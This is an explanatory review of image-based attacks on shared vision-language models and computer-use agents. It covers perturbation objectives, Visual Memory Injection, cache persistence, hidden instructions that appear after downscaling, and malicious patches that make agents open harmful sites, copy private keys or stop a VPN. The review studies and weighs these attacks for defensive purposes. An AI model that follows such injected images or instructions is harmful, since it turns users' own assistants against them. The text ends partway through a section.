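# Shared-input attacks on multimodal models with many users: how they work and which ones matter

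## How one input can reach many users of a multimodal model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out, such as sending a message or editing a file. A company that runs a VLM usually runs the same model for all its users. The images it processes for them often come from places where strangers can add content, such as web pages, chat channels, document stores and the memories of other AI agents. In a shared-model attack, one party places an image in one of these places, and it harms other people who rely on the same model or service.

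*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) is an early study of whether a malicious stranger could harm an honest user. Other researchers at the time were showing that a malicious user can get a model to ignore its safety training by giving it a doctored picture. Schlarmann and Hein changed photographs so slightly that a viewer would hardly notice, and got OpenFlamingo, an open-source VLM, to caption them with text they had chosen, including a request to reset a password.

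### The path of an image

Developers can give an image to Anthropic's Claude models in three ways: include it in the request, provide the web address of an image hosted elsewhere, or upload a file once and refer to it in many later requests. The sender determines the pixels of an image included in the request, while whoever controls the host determines what a web address delivers. Every request that refers to an uploaded file uses the same stored copy.

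Software often supplies the image without anyone choosing it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store and gives the model the items it finds along with the user's question. A computer-use agent, a VLM that operates a computer through clicks, keys or code, takes screenshots and processes whatever is on the screen.

The service then shrinks large images. Anthropic caps the long edge at 1568 pixels for its standard models and 2576 for its high-resolution ones. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image sent to GPT-5.6 is reduced from 35,344 patches (small square blocks of pixels) to 2,500. Shrinking an image this much can ruin an attack, because it blends neighbouring pixels and may wash out a pattern that the attacker computed for the full-size picture. It can also make an attack possible by revealing instructions hidden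 in the original image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes large images whose hidden instructions became legible only after automatic downscaling. The firm's researchers used them to extract user data through several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool. If a service resizes every user's images in the same way, an attacker needs to work out the procedure only once for all users.

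The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns the pixels into lists of numbers called features. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, describes a typical arrangement in its technical report on Qwen3-VL. The encoder passes its features to a small network called a merger, which compresses each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. The language model receives the visual tokens along with the tokens of the user's text. The formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for text packed into images, gives 784 visual tokens for an 896 × 896 pixel picture in Qwen3-VL.

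Developers of multimodal models often build on the same public encoders. The Qwen team started its encoder from the published weights of SigLIP-2, and Moonshot AI started the encoder of its Kimi-VL from the older SigLIP. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on Multimodal Models*, warn that a VLM assembled from ready-made parts may inherit their weaknesses. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an attacker can make an image against an open model and use it on any system with the same encoder. However, both Qwen and Moonshot trained their encoders further, so the final weights differ from the public ones. It is reasonable to suspect that a model inherits weaknesses from the public encoder it started from, but each case needs to be tested.

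The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on everything in the context, including the visual tokens. Nothing in this calculation marks the user's words as instructions and the picture as data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. Training can make a model tend to treat the two differently, but it doesn't guarantee this. In a plain chat, the model produces text that a person reads, but in an agent it can also produce a tool call that software carries out without anyone checking it.

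### Four kinds of sharing

In the simplest case, the users share only the model. Someone posts a picture, and many people download it and put it into their own separate chats. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) presents an attack of this kind, using pictures striking enough that people would want to ask a chatbot about them. Because the same weights process the same pixels in every chat, an image that works in one has a good chance of working in another, provided that it still works when users ask different questions.

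Other systems serve many people from one shared source, such as a company's document store, a group channel with an agent in it, or a memory that an agent keeps between tasks. An image placed there can affect people who never handle it or know that it exists. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) posted an image to a public Discord channel, and an agent connected to the channel overwrote one of its owner's instruction files.

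Agents can also spread an attacker's image by forwarding it to each other or by saving it where another agent will retrieve it. The attacker places the image once, and how far it spreads depends on how the agents are connected and whether each one passes it on.

In the last kind of sharing, one server may process requests from many customers and reuse stored intermediate results when a new request begins the same way as an earlier one. The attacker's image need not enter the victim's conversation, because the two requests share hardware and the software that schedules it.

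These arrangements combine in practice. A picture in a shared store may reach one agent through retrieval and a dozen others through forwarding. Distinguishing the arrangements still helps, because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. For example, restricting who can write to a company's document store doesn't stop anyone from posting photographs on the internet.

### Third-party attacks and jailbreaks

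Much of the research on images that subvert VLMs is about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safety training should prevent. In the usual jailbreak experiment, the person who submits the input also wants the output. In a third-party attack, the input harms an honest user who did not make it.

NIST's taxonomy makes much the same distinction. It classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's primary user and only needs to be able to send queries. Indirect prompt injection requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the model will take in. NIST adds that in many cases the primary user is the one harmed.

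Jailbreak results are common and often dramatic. Of the 65 works that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulate in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 21 mainly target safety training and 14 aim to control the model's behaviour. In one test in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026), images with changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range got a model to comply with 100% of the disinformation prompts.

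That result by itself shows very little about harm to other users of the model, because the experimenter supplied the disinformation request along with the image. An honest user makes no such request and may well get an ordinary answer from the same image. Chen and colleagues note that in a jailbreak the user already provides the malicious goal, so the image doesn't have to compete with an independent, legitimate task. A third-party attacker's image has to displace such a task, usually without the attacker knowing what it will be. Unlike a jailbreaker, the attacker also has to get the image in front of the victim and make it look harmless.

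Jailbreaks can also seriously harm outsiders when someone uses the forbidden output to defraud or attack them. But these victims need not be users of the model, and the harm doesn't reach them through the shared model. For shared-model attacks, a jailbreak paper is evidence that pixels can greatly change a model's output. Testing whether they can do so in another user's conversation requires a separate experiment.

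### How small pixel changes steer a model

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes, computed to make a model produce an output the attacker chose. Given an original image $x$, a user's text $t$ and a target text $\hat{y}$, the attacker looks for the altered image $\tilde{x}$ that maximizes $p(\hat{y} \mid t, \tilde{x})$, the probability that the model outputs the target text. No pixel value may differ from the original by more than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

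The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated as the strongest attack available to anyone who relies on gradients alone. Adapted to a target text, one step of it is:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \log p(\hat{y} \mid t, x_k))\big)$$

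The gradient $\nabla_x$ tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the target text more likely. The sign function keeps only the direction. Each value moves by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. Then the attacker computes a new gradient and repeats. (The method is a "descent" because researchers usually write it as reducing a loss. Raising the log-probability of the target is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

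With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the step is 3 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 123, then 126. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. A value that starts at 250 can fall to 242 but can rise only to 255, the top of the scale. In papers, this budget appears as 8/255, about 3% of the range. A change that small is hard to see in one pixel, but an 896 × 896 colour image has about 2.4 million values, and the attack adjusts all of them towards the same goal.

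The attack succeeds more often when the search runs for more steps. With a budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein got their target caption from OpenFlamingo on 12% of images after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Longer targets were harder. At 500 steps and the same budget, a false sentence about vaccine side effects succeeded on 4% of images, but raising the budget to 4/255 increased that to about 84%. They kept budgets small because an honest user must not notice the change. The jailbreak studies they compared their work with allowed 16/255 or more, or set no limit, which makes sense because only the attacker sees the image in those cases.

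All of this assumes that the attacker knows the prompt $t$, which a third party rarely does. The usual solution is a universal perturbation, which works across many prompts, images or contexts. The attacker optimises it over a collection of likely questions, hoping that it will also work for questions outside the collection. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) aims for a single altered image that draws the same target response whatever the user asks.

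An attacker can also target the encoder without dictating the wording of the model's answer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures until their features resembled those of a different picture. For example, they altered a photograph of a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy so that its features resembled those of a prenatal supplement. When asked whether the medicine was safe, the model answered truthfully, but about the supplement. Training a model to refuse bad requests doesn't help, because this attack breaks no safety rule and injects no instruction.

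Reported success rates for perturbations depend on what counts as success. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) had a simulated honest user ask four open VLMs ordinary questions about perturbed images, and compared 6,615 answers with those for the clean versions. By their automatic measure, 66.4% of the answers had changed, but only 0.756% contained any of the attacker's chosen content, and two gave it verbatim. Counting every changed answer as a success would overstate the attacker's control, because most of those users would have received a muddled reply and no message from the attacker. The low figure is partly due to the method, which passes the attack through a second network that erases some of the payload. Precise control is possible under conditions that favour the attacker. Schlarmann and Hein optimised directly against one model and reached 100% success for a short caption at 4/255.

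In visual prompt injection, the attacker instead writes readable instructions into the image and relies on the model's ability to read text and its training to follow instructions. The attacker needs no gradients and can revise the wording by trial and error. However, a person can also read the text unless it is small, faint or, as in the Trail of Bits case, legible only after resizing. A filter that extracts text from images can also find the instructions, but not a perturbation, which contains no words.

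### What the attacker knows about the model

Computing the gradient in the formula requires the model's weights. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has the weights, as anyone can when the developer publishes them. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

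One of a black-box attacker's two main options is to query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that help. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* used this method to make jailbreak images. In some settings, its attack matched or beat the white-box attack used for comparison, though optimisation took 10 to 19 hours for the two models whose times the paper highlights. Testing is easy on a service with many users because the attacker can open an account, try inputs privately on the same model the victims use, and publish only those that worked.

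The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes the image on a model whose weights are public and hopes that it also works on one whose weights are secret. Transfer attacks have long been weaker than attacks that use the target's own weights. A network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against perturbations classified 64% of small photographs correctly under transferred attacks, compared with 46% when the attacker had its weights. Results for VLMs are mixed. Zhang and colleagues report reliable transfer when the aim is misrecognition, but Chen and colleagues report a success rate of zero for the gradient-based transfer attacks they tried, which aimed at harmful disclosures and tool calls.

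### Five questions for judging a case

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works once the necessary conditions are met. To judge how much the attack matters for people who share a model, we also need to know what those conditions are and what happens after the attack works. Five questions cover most of this.

1. What access to the model does the attacker need? An attack that requires the weights threatens users of open models directly, and users of closed ones only if it transfers. An attack that needs only queries is open to anyone with an account.

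2. Where must he be able to place content? Anybody can post a photograph on social media. Writing to a company's internal document store may take an employee's login, or a supplier whose files the company imports unchecked.

3. How many users does one input reach? The number of people who scroll past a picture is the wrong figure. What counts is how many have a model process it and then do whatever sets off the attack, which may be as specific as asking for advice about shares.

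4. How long does it persist? In many chat systems an image stays in the context until the conversation ends, as Schlarmann and Hein stress in their 2026 paper. A file in a store stays until someone removes it. And if an agent has rewritten its own instructions because of an image, deleting the image does not undo the change.

5. What is the model able to do? A chatbot without tools can mislead its user or produce gibberish. An agent with access to files, messages or a command line can leak data and run code. That power also makes the attacker's job more exacting, because a tool call has to be right to the letter: Chen and colleagues note that one spelling error in it can make the whole attempt fail.

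## A manipulated picture that many people upload to their own chats

Schlarmann and Hein published an attack called Visual Memory Injection (VMI) in February 2026. The attacker alters an attractive photograph and posts it on social media or a stock photo site. If someone downloads an altered photo of a little-known fortress in Bulgaria, gives it to a VLM and asks where the place is, the model names the fortress correctly. It then answers questions about email, snooker and used cars much as it normally would, but recommends GameStop when the user asks which stock to buy.

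Earlier attacks with perturbed images weren't suited to a picture that many people upload to their own chats. Some made the model produce the attacker's text whatever the user asked, which is also the aim of *Attention Hijacking*. A user who gets a stock tip in reply to a question about snooker will suspect something is wrong. Other attacks worked only if the user typed a particular prompt straight after uploading the picture, and an attacker who has only posted the picture can't control what users type.

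### Why the picture stays in the conversation

A language model doesn't remember a conversation between turns. Each time the user writes something, the chat software supplies the model with the whole exchange so far. This includes the picture from the first turn, since the user may well ask another question about it. Schlarmann and Hein write the probability of the answer $y^{(i)}$ at turn $i$ as

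$$p(y^{(i)} \mid c^{(i)} \oplus t^{(i)}, x)$$

where $t^{(i)}$ is the new question, $c^{(i)}$ is the text of all earlier questions and answers, $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text, and $x$ is the picture. The picture is in this formula at turn 27 just as it is at turn 1, even if nobody has mentioned it since.

The model draws on the picture through attention, the step in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive. Servers usually store keys and values in a KV cache (key/value cache) to avoid recomputing them at every turn. New tokens can attend to the picture with or without this cache.

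### Anchoring and context-cycling

The attacker chooses two pairs of questions and answers in advance. The anchor pair is a likely first question $t_a$, such as "Where is this place?", with its normal answer $y_a$. The target pair is a trigger question $t_\star$, such as "Which stock should I buy?", with the answer $y_\star$ that the attacker wants. VMI then searches for the altered picture $\tilde{x}$ that solves

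$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; \log p(y_a \mid t_a, \tilde{x}) + \log p(y_\star \mid c^{(k)} \oplus t_\star, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps the changes within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

The anchor term, on the left, rewards a picture for which the model still gives the normal first answer. The target term rewards a picture for which the model gives the attacker's answer to the trigger question after a conversation $c^{(k)}$. Adding the two logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a picture scores poorly if either probability is low. If the normal answer has a probability of 0.9 and the target 0.5, the product is 0.45. If the normal answer has a probability of 0.01 and the target 0.99, the product is about 0.01. Without the anchor term, the search tends to find pictures of the second kind, which make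 the model give the target answer immediately.

The formula doesn't score the answers between the first question and the trigger. The attacker assumes that a model that behaves normally at the start will keep doing so until the trigger, and it mostly does.

The attacker doesn't know how long the user will chat before raising the topic. Schlarmann and Hein deal with this by changing $c^{(k)}$ during the search, a method they call context-cycling. The conversation begins with only the anchor question and its answer. Every five optimisation steps, the procedure adds another question and answer on an unrelated subject. When the conversation reaches its maximum of eight turns, the procedure starts again from the shortest version. The answers in these conversations are ones the model gave when it saw the unaltered picture. If a picture works only at one conversation length, it soon fails at another,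 and the search has to correct it.

### What the experiments showed

Schlarmann and Hein attacked three open-weight models of about 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They paired 20 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, with a recommendation for a Motorola phone or a nonexistent "Apple iCar". They paired 20 pictures of striking but not very well-known landmarks with a recommendation to buy GameStop stock or to vote for the "National Freedom Party". The budget was 8/255 and each search ran for 2,000 steps.

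The test conversations were much longer than those used in the optimisation. Each began with the question about the picture, followed by up to 25 other questions and then the trigger, for a maximum of 27 turns. The model wrote all its own answers, whereas the optimisation used prepared text. One set of questions partly overlapped with those used in the optimisation. Two other sets were entirely new, and one of these was a single continuous discussion about planning a holiday.

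An attack counted as a success only if no earlier answer contained a target keyword and the answer to the trigger contained the target's keywords, named no competitor and included no refusal. An attack that made the model recommend GameStop at turn 3 and again at turn 27 therefore counted as a failure. To check this automatic rule, Schlarmann and Hein had four people review a sample of turns from successful conversations. The reviewers agreed with the rule every time and judged 95.2% of the earlier answers helpful. But the rule doesn't detect every way the picture affects answers. In one successful conversation, Qwen2.5-VL began its advice about email with "You cannot organize your email inbox using this picture", and in another it suggested a holiday in Seville, where the photographed landmark stands.

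VMI succeeded at least sometimes for every combination of model and target, and it still worked when more than 10,000 tokens separated the picture from the trigger. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was the most susceptible in most settings. The paper plots success rates as curves against conversation length, so these comparisons are more reliable than percentages read off the curves. Rewording both the first question and the trigger lowered success slightly, but the attack still worked, for example when users asked for "a good stock to bet on".

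The models often made up reasons for the recommendation. Qwen3-VL described the National Freedom Party as progressive in one conversation and as a party that would reduce regulation in another. Qwen2.5-VL praised the safety features of the non-existent car. Nobody had optimised the picture to produce these arguments. The attack only has to make the model give the recommendation, and the model then generates supporting arguments as it normally would. The model's explanation can also undermine the recommendation. In one conversation, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac as the user's next car and then explained that it was a desktop computer.

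Schlarmann and Hein tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time, using Qwen3-VL and the stock target. Their own 2023 method, which optimises for a single question and answer, failed almost completely after the first turn, largely because the target leaked into unrelated answers. Adding the anchor fixed most of the leakage but helped only in very short conversations. Adding a fixed eight-turn conversation helped considerably at all lengths, and cycling through the lengths gave the best results. The attack did worse on the holiday conversation with 8,000 steps than with 2,000, a sign that the picture had become too closely fitted to the practice questions.

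### What happens when the picture leaves the context

If the attack depends on the picture being present at the trigger, removing the picture beforehand should stop it. Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for the original VMI in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*. They prevented Qwen3-VL from attending to the picture once the trigger question arrived, and the attack's success rate fell to 0%.

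They then made pictures designed to keep working after they were removed. During the search, they computed the target term with the picture already hidden. The picture could then affect the answer only through the keys and values of later tokens, which the model had computed while the picture was still visible. With the same images, targets and budget as Schlarmann and Hein, these pictures succeeded about 80–90% of the time for the stock and party targets and 40–60% for the car and phone. The landmarks always carried the stock and party targets, so either the pictures or the targets could explain the difference. In one version, the model had access to the picture only while answering the first question.

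The effect fades as the conversation grows. The phone attack's success rate dropped to about 20% in the longest of these tests. An attacker can slow the decline by using longer conversations in the search. When Dobre and colleagues allowed up to 12 unrelated turns instead of 6, the stock attack still worked after 100 turns on 85% of the landmark pictures, compared with 50% before. These figures count the best of three attempts for each picture, which is a fair assumption for an attacker who can test before posting, but the average over all attempts was only 42%.

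When a long conversation fills the context, some systems replace the older turns with a summary. Dobre and colleagues tested a system that keeps the KV cache of the summary and discards everything before it except the system prompt. The attack succeeded in 89% of conversations if the model could see the picture while writing the summary, and in 70% if it had seen the picture only at the first question, again with the best of three attempts. A summary that mentioned the target counted as a failure, so the successful attacks didn't pass on their message through the words of the summary. The rates drop to 64% and 57% if success also requires a coherent summary, a coherent recommendation and no unusable answer along the way.

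All of this depends on the system keeping results that it computed while the picture was visible. When Dobre and colleagues took the text of an attacked conversation and recomputed the cache with the clean picture, the target never appeared. A service that deletes an image and recomputes the rest should therefore be safe from this version of the attack, at some cost in time and computing power. The simplest precaution for a user is to start a new chat before asking for advice about money. Even this may not be enough for agents that save what they see for later. Attacks on agents' long-term memory succeeded about 60% of the time in tests by Bouzidi (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*

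### Several pictures read together

Schlarmann and Hein's conversations contain only one picture, but people also ask models to compare photographs, and an assistant reading a web page may process a dozen images at once. Someone who places an advert on the page controls one or two of those images and doesn't know how many others there will be or what order they will come in. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues designed universal perturbations for this case in *LAMP* (2026). The attacker adds the same two patterns to two pictures, whatever they show.

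Their aim is much more modest than VMI's, because any wrong answer from the model counts as success. They computed the patterns on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, with a budget of 12/255. They optimized the patterns to make correct answers less likely and to push the model's internal states and attention away from what they would be for clean pictures. They also optimized them to weaken the model's association between a picture and its label ("image 1", "image 2"), so that the attack wouldn't depend on where the picture appears.

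The most interesting part is what Ishmam and colleagues call the contagious term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctg}} = -\sum_{i \in C,\; j \in N} \bar{a}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over all the model's layers and attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). $C$ is the set of clean tokens and $N$ the set of tokens from perturbed pictures. The search minimises this quantity, which, because of the minus sign, increases the attention from clean tokens to perturbed ones. Since each token takes in information from the tokens it attends to, a perturbed picture can partly corrupt the model's representation of an untouched photograph alongside it.

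On average across seven models and five sets of questions, LAMP produced wrong answers 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the strongest earlier attacks. LAMP used only one of the seven models to make its patterns. Perturbing two pictures instead of one increased success markedly, but perturbing more than two made little difference. On NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence about two pictures is true, a model that couldn't read the pictures and guessed at random would be wrong about half the time. LAMP's average there was 59.7%, which is not much higher.

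It is less clear how much of this is due to contagion. On the Mantis-Eval benchmark, success with the contagious term was 73.4%. The paper gives two figures for success without it, 70.3% and 61.1%, so the gain could be 3 points or 12. LAMP also reached 68–73% on Mantis-CLIP with questions about a single picture, where there is no clean picture to infect. And it worked almost as well when the perturbed pictures came last as when they came first. In most language models, tokens attend only to what precedes them, so pictures at the end can't affect clean ones before them. Ishmam and colleagues show that the clean tokens attend more to the perturbed pictures, but the corruption probably reaches the answer mostly through the question and the model's own words, which can attend to those pictures directly.

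Disrupting an answer seems much easier than choosing its content. In Liu and Lao's experiment, more answers changed than contained the injected message. Disruption also seems to carry over more easily to other models. Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, report that images designed to make a model incoherent also affected closed models such as GPT-5.1. They propose putting such images on websites to keep AI agents from operating reliably there. That could be a nuisance for many users, but it wouldn't let an attacker persuade them to do something specific, such as buy a particular stock.

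### How many people could one picture manipulate?

Schlarmann and Hein conclude that large-scale manipulation of users is feasible. Their experiments show that a picture can manipulate a model's answer late in an otherwise normal conversation. The claim about scale also depends on who uploads the picture, which model they use and what they ask next, but the study didn't examine these factors.

The attacker needs the weights of the model or of a close relative. Schlarmann and Hein made pictures for Qwen3-VL and tried them on two models that others had fine-tuned from it, SEA-LION and the medical model QoQ-Med3. The stock attack worked about as well on both as on the original. This matters because a company may keep its own weights secret while building on a public model, and its users would still be exposed. But Schlarmann and Hein describe attacks on models available only through an API as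 an open challenge. The later attack by Dobre and colleagues also requires the weights, and they didn't test whether it transfers to other models. Neither study gives evidence that VMI would work on someone using a closed model with no public relative.

The user then has to do several things that the attacker can't control. Suppose a million people see the picture, one in a thousand uploads it to a chatbot, and one in ten of those uses a vulnerable model. That leaves 100 people. If one in a hundred of them then asks about stocks in the same chat, and the attack works half the time, the expected number of victims is 0.5. These proportions are invented, and the true ones may be higher, but they show how a picture seen by many people can produce few victims.

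An attacker can improve these odds by testing each picture on the model before posting it, so a low success rate mostly means he needs more computing time. If one picture in five works and the results are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one usable picture. He could also choose a trigger that follows naturally from the photograph, since people who upload a picture of a car are much more likely than most to ask which car they should buy. Schlarmann and Hein deliberately used unrelated topics, which made theirs a demanding test of persistence.

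The perturbation may also be lost before the picture reaches the model. In the experiments, the model received the attacker's picture at 224 × 224 pixels. Social media sites often resize and recompress the pictures people post, many users would take a screenshot instead of downloading the file, and the chat service may resize the picture again. Schlarmann and Hein report no tests of these steps. An attacker could search for a perturbation that withstands typical resizing and compression, but each added condition makes the search harder.

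Finally, the user has to believe the answer. The clean model normally declines to recommend a stock, so a regular user may find it odd to be told to buy GameStop immediately. A phone recommendation with plausible reasons would arouse less suspicion than a voting instruction. The four participants in the user study judged whether an answer contained the target, and nobody measured whether such answers change what people buy or how they vote. The most exposed users are probably those of a shopping assistant built on a well-known open model, where people normally upload a photograph and ask what to buy.

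## An image on a web page or desktop that hijacks computer-use agents

A picture posted for chatbot users has no effect until someone uploads it, but computer-use agents capture wallpaper, adverts and strangers' posts in their screenshots. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, first posted in March 2025) describes an attack that uses Malicious Image Patches (MIPs). These are perturbed pictures that make an agent output commands the attacker chose, even if the user only asked it to set a timer.

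### What each step of the agent demands of the attacker

The agents in the study work in a loop. The software takes a screenshot, and a screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, icons and text it finds and lists them with their positions. The software resizes the annotated screenshot and gives it to the VLM, along with the list, the user's request, the system prompt and notes on earlier steps. The VLM writes some reasoning and a few lines of code, and the software runs the code.

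The attacker controls only one region of the screen, such as the picture in a post, so the perturbation $\delta$ must be zero everywhere else. Its values must also be whole numbers, because a screenshot stores each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255. Gradient steps produce fractions, so Aichberger and colleagues rounded the perturbation after every step.

The parser is harder to handle because it provides no gradients for the search to follow. Aichberger and colleagues therefore ran the parser first and optimised the patch on the screenshot with the boxes already drawn. This works only if the parser draws the same boxes once the patch is in place, and a box across the patch would overwrite some of its pixels. So they put the patch where there were no boxes. If the page layout fixed the patch's position, they changed the picture until the parser drew no box on it.

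Resizing comes next. The resizing function may not provide gradients either, so the researchers substituted a similar function that does. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p\big(\hat{y} \mid t,\, q(s+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 25,\;\; \delta \text{ whole-numbered and zero outside the patch}$$

where $s$ is the annotated screenshot, $q$ the resizing, $t$ all the text the model receives and $\hat{y}$ the attacker's commands.

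Finally, the software only runs code in the right format, so a nearly correct command may do nothing. Aichberger and colleagues continued each search until the model gave every token of the target a probability above 99%. A high threshold matters when the model samples its tokens, because their probabilities multiply. One target was 52 tokens long, and $0.99^{52}$ is about 0.59, so even at that threshold the model could miss it two times in five. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, it would produce the target every time.

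### The tests in Windows Agent Arena

Aichberger and colleagues ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft environment in which agents carry out tasks on a Windows computer. Their main agent used the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision and the parser OmniParser. They put patches in the centre of a desktop wallpaper and in a post on the social network Bluesky. The patches were designed to make the agent either open a pornographic website or open a terminal and run a command meant to overload the machine. A trial counted as a success only if the model's output matched the target output exactly.

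Some patches were made for a single request on a single screen. Others were optimised over 12 requests and 12 screens, then tested on 12 new requests and 12 new screens. The table shows the range of success rates across the placements and targets. At temperature 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities.

| Patch made for | Tested on | Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
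| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New screens, after several steps (Bluesky only) | 42–67% | 38–45% |

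Patches optimised on a single screen stopped working when the icons moved or the surrounding posts changed. Optimising across a dozen screens solved this, but it took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. The new parser produced different boxes and descriptions, which made some patches much less effective but barely affected others.

For the last row, the researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest content on Bluesky, starting from a desktop with no open windows. It needed up to ten steps to reach the site, and by then its input included a record of its actions. They then inserted the patch into prepared screenshots of the site. At temperature 1, the agent reached Bluesky in only one run out of five, so the figures in that column are based on very little data. Low temperatures made the agent more reliable, and generally the patches too.

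These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. The wallpaper patch measured 1000 × 1000 pixels in a 3239 × 2159 screenshot, about a seventh of the area, and the Bluesky picture was only slightly smaller. The perturbation budget of 25/255 was about three times that of Visual Memory Injection, although the researchers weakened the perturbation towards the edges of the wallpaper patch. No icon ever covered the wallpaper patch, and the post was always first in the feed. The "new screens" therefore changed the patch's surroundings but not its position. The attacker also had the model's weights, and a patch optimised for three Llama models failed on a fourth.

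### When the patch moves

On a real website, the attacker seldom knows where the picture will appear, because search results and feeds change between visits and between users. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested the MIP method on simulated versions of six websites, including Amazon and the video site Bilibili, varying both the picture's position and the content around it. The average success rate on four open models was only 6–11%.

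Chameleon, a later and stronger attack, optimises its images on a large supply of simulated pages and rewards those that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the page. Average success rose to between 17% and 50%, depending on the model. Most of the gain came from the simulated pages. On OS-Atlas, success was 32.6% with the full method, 28.0% without the attention reward, and 16.7% when just 100 manually collected screenshots replaced the simulated pages.

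Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the earlier attacks as having close to no success, but a 6–11% success rate is not negligible when success means somebody else's agent opens a malicious website.

 

A patch made for one position can stop working when it is moved. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed a 700 × 500 patch on web pages they controlled. The patch made the model output the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position, but in none of 96 trials across eight surrounding positions. A likely reason is that the vision encoder divides the screenshot into fixed squares, so moving the patch changes which of its pixels fall into the same square.

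Wallpaper avoids much of this problem because it doesn't move. But a different monitor may show it at a different size, and a maximised window hides it from the agent.

### From a command in the output to damage on the computer

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's output matched the target text, whereas Liu and colleagues also checked what happened to the computer. Liu's team tested five open models, each with software that turned its output into actions. The attacker's goals included copying the user's private login key into another folder, changing a configuration file and stopping a VPN. Across 600 cases, the models produced the attacker's command 84.5% of the time. The software parsed it as the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

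The gap between producing the command and doing the damage varied greatly between agents. Qwen3.5-4B produced the command in 89% of cases and did the damage in 56%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced it every time but never did the damage, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions. A more competent agent might well have completed the attack, so these errors are not a reliable defense.

In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then went back to helping the user install a program. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack. However, the setup made the attack easier because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal.

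The 20.3% figure can't be applied as is to MIPs. The agent in Windows Agent Arena runs the model's Python code directly, so a correct command has fewer chances to fail. Still, an exact match in the output is evidence that the attack reached the last step, and whether it did damage has to be checked separately.

### Changing what the agent clicks or buys

An attacker who wants a sale only needs the agent to choose their product, not to write out 52 exact tokens. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) studies a seller who uploads a perturbed product picture to an online shop. The agent sees five products and has to choose one. The seller doesn't know what position the picture will be in or which products will appear beside it.

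Their attack, PRAC, leaves the wording of the output alone. It maximises the share of the model's visual attention that goes to the seller's picture:

$$\log \frac{\Psi(P)}{\Psi(V)}$$

Here $\Psi(P)$ is the output tokens' attention to the picture, and $\Psi(V)$ is their attention to the whole screenshot. The search averages this over all five positions and changes the competing products as it runs.

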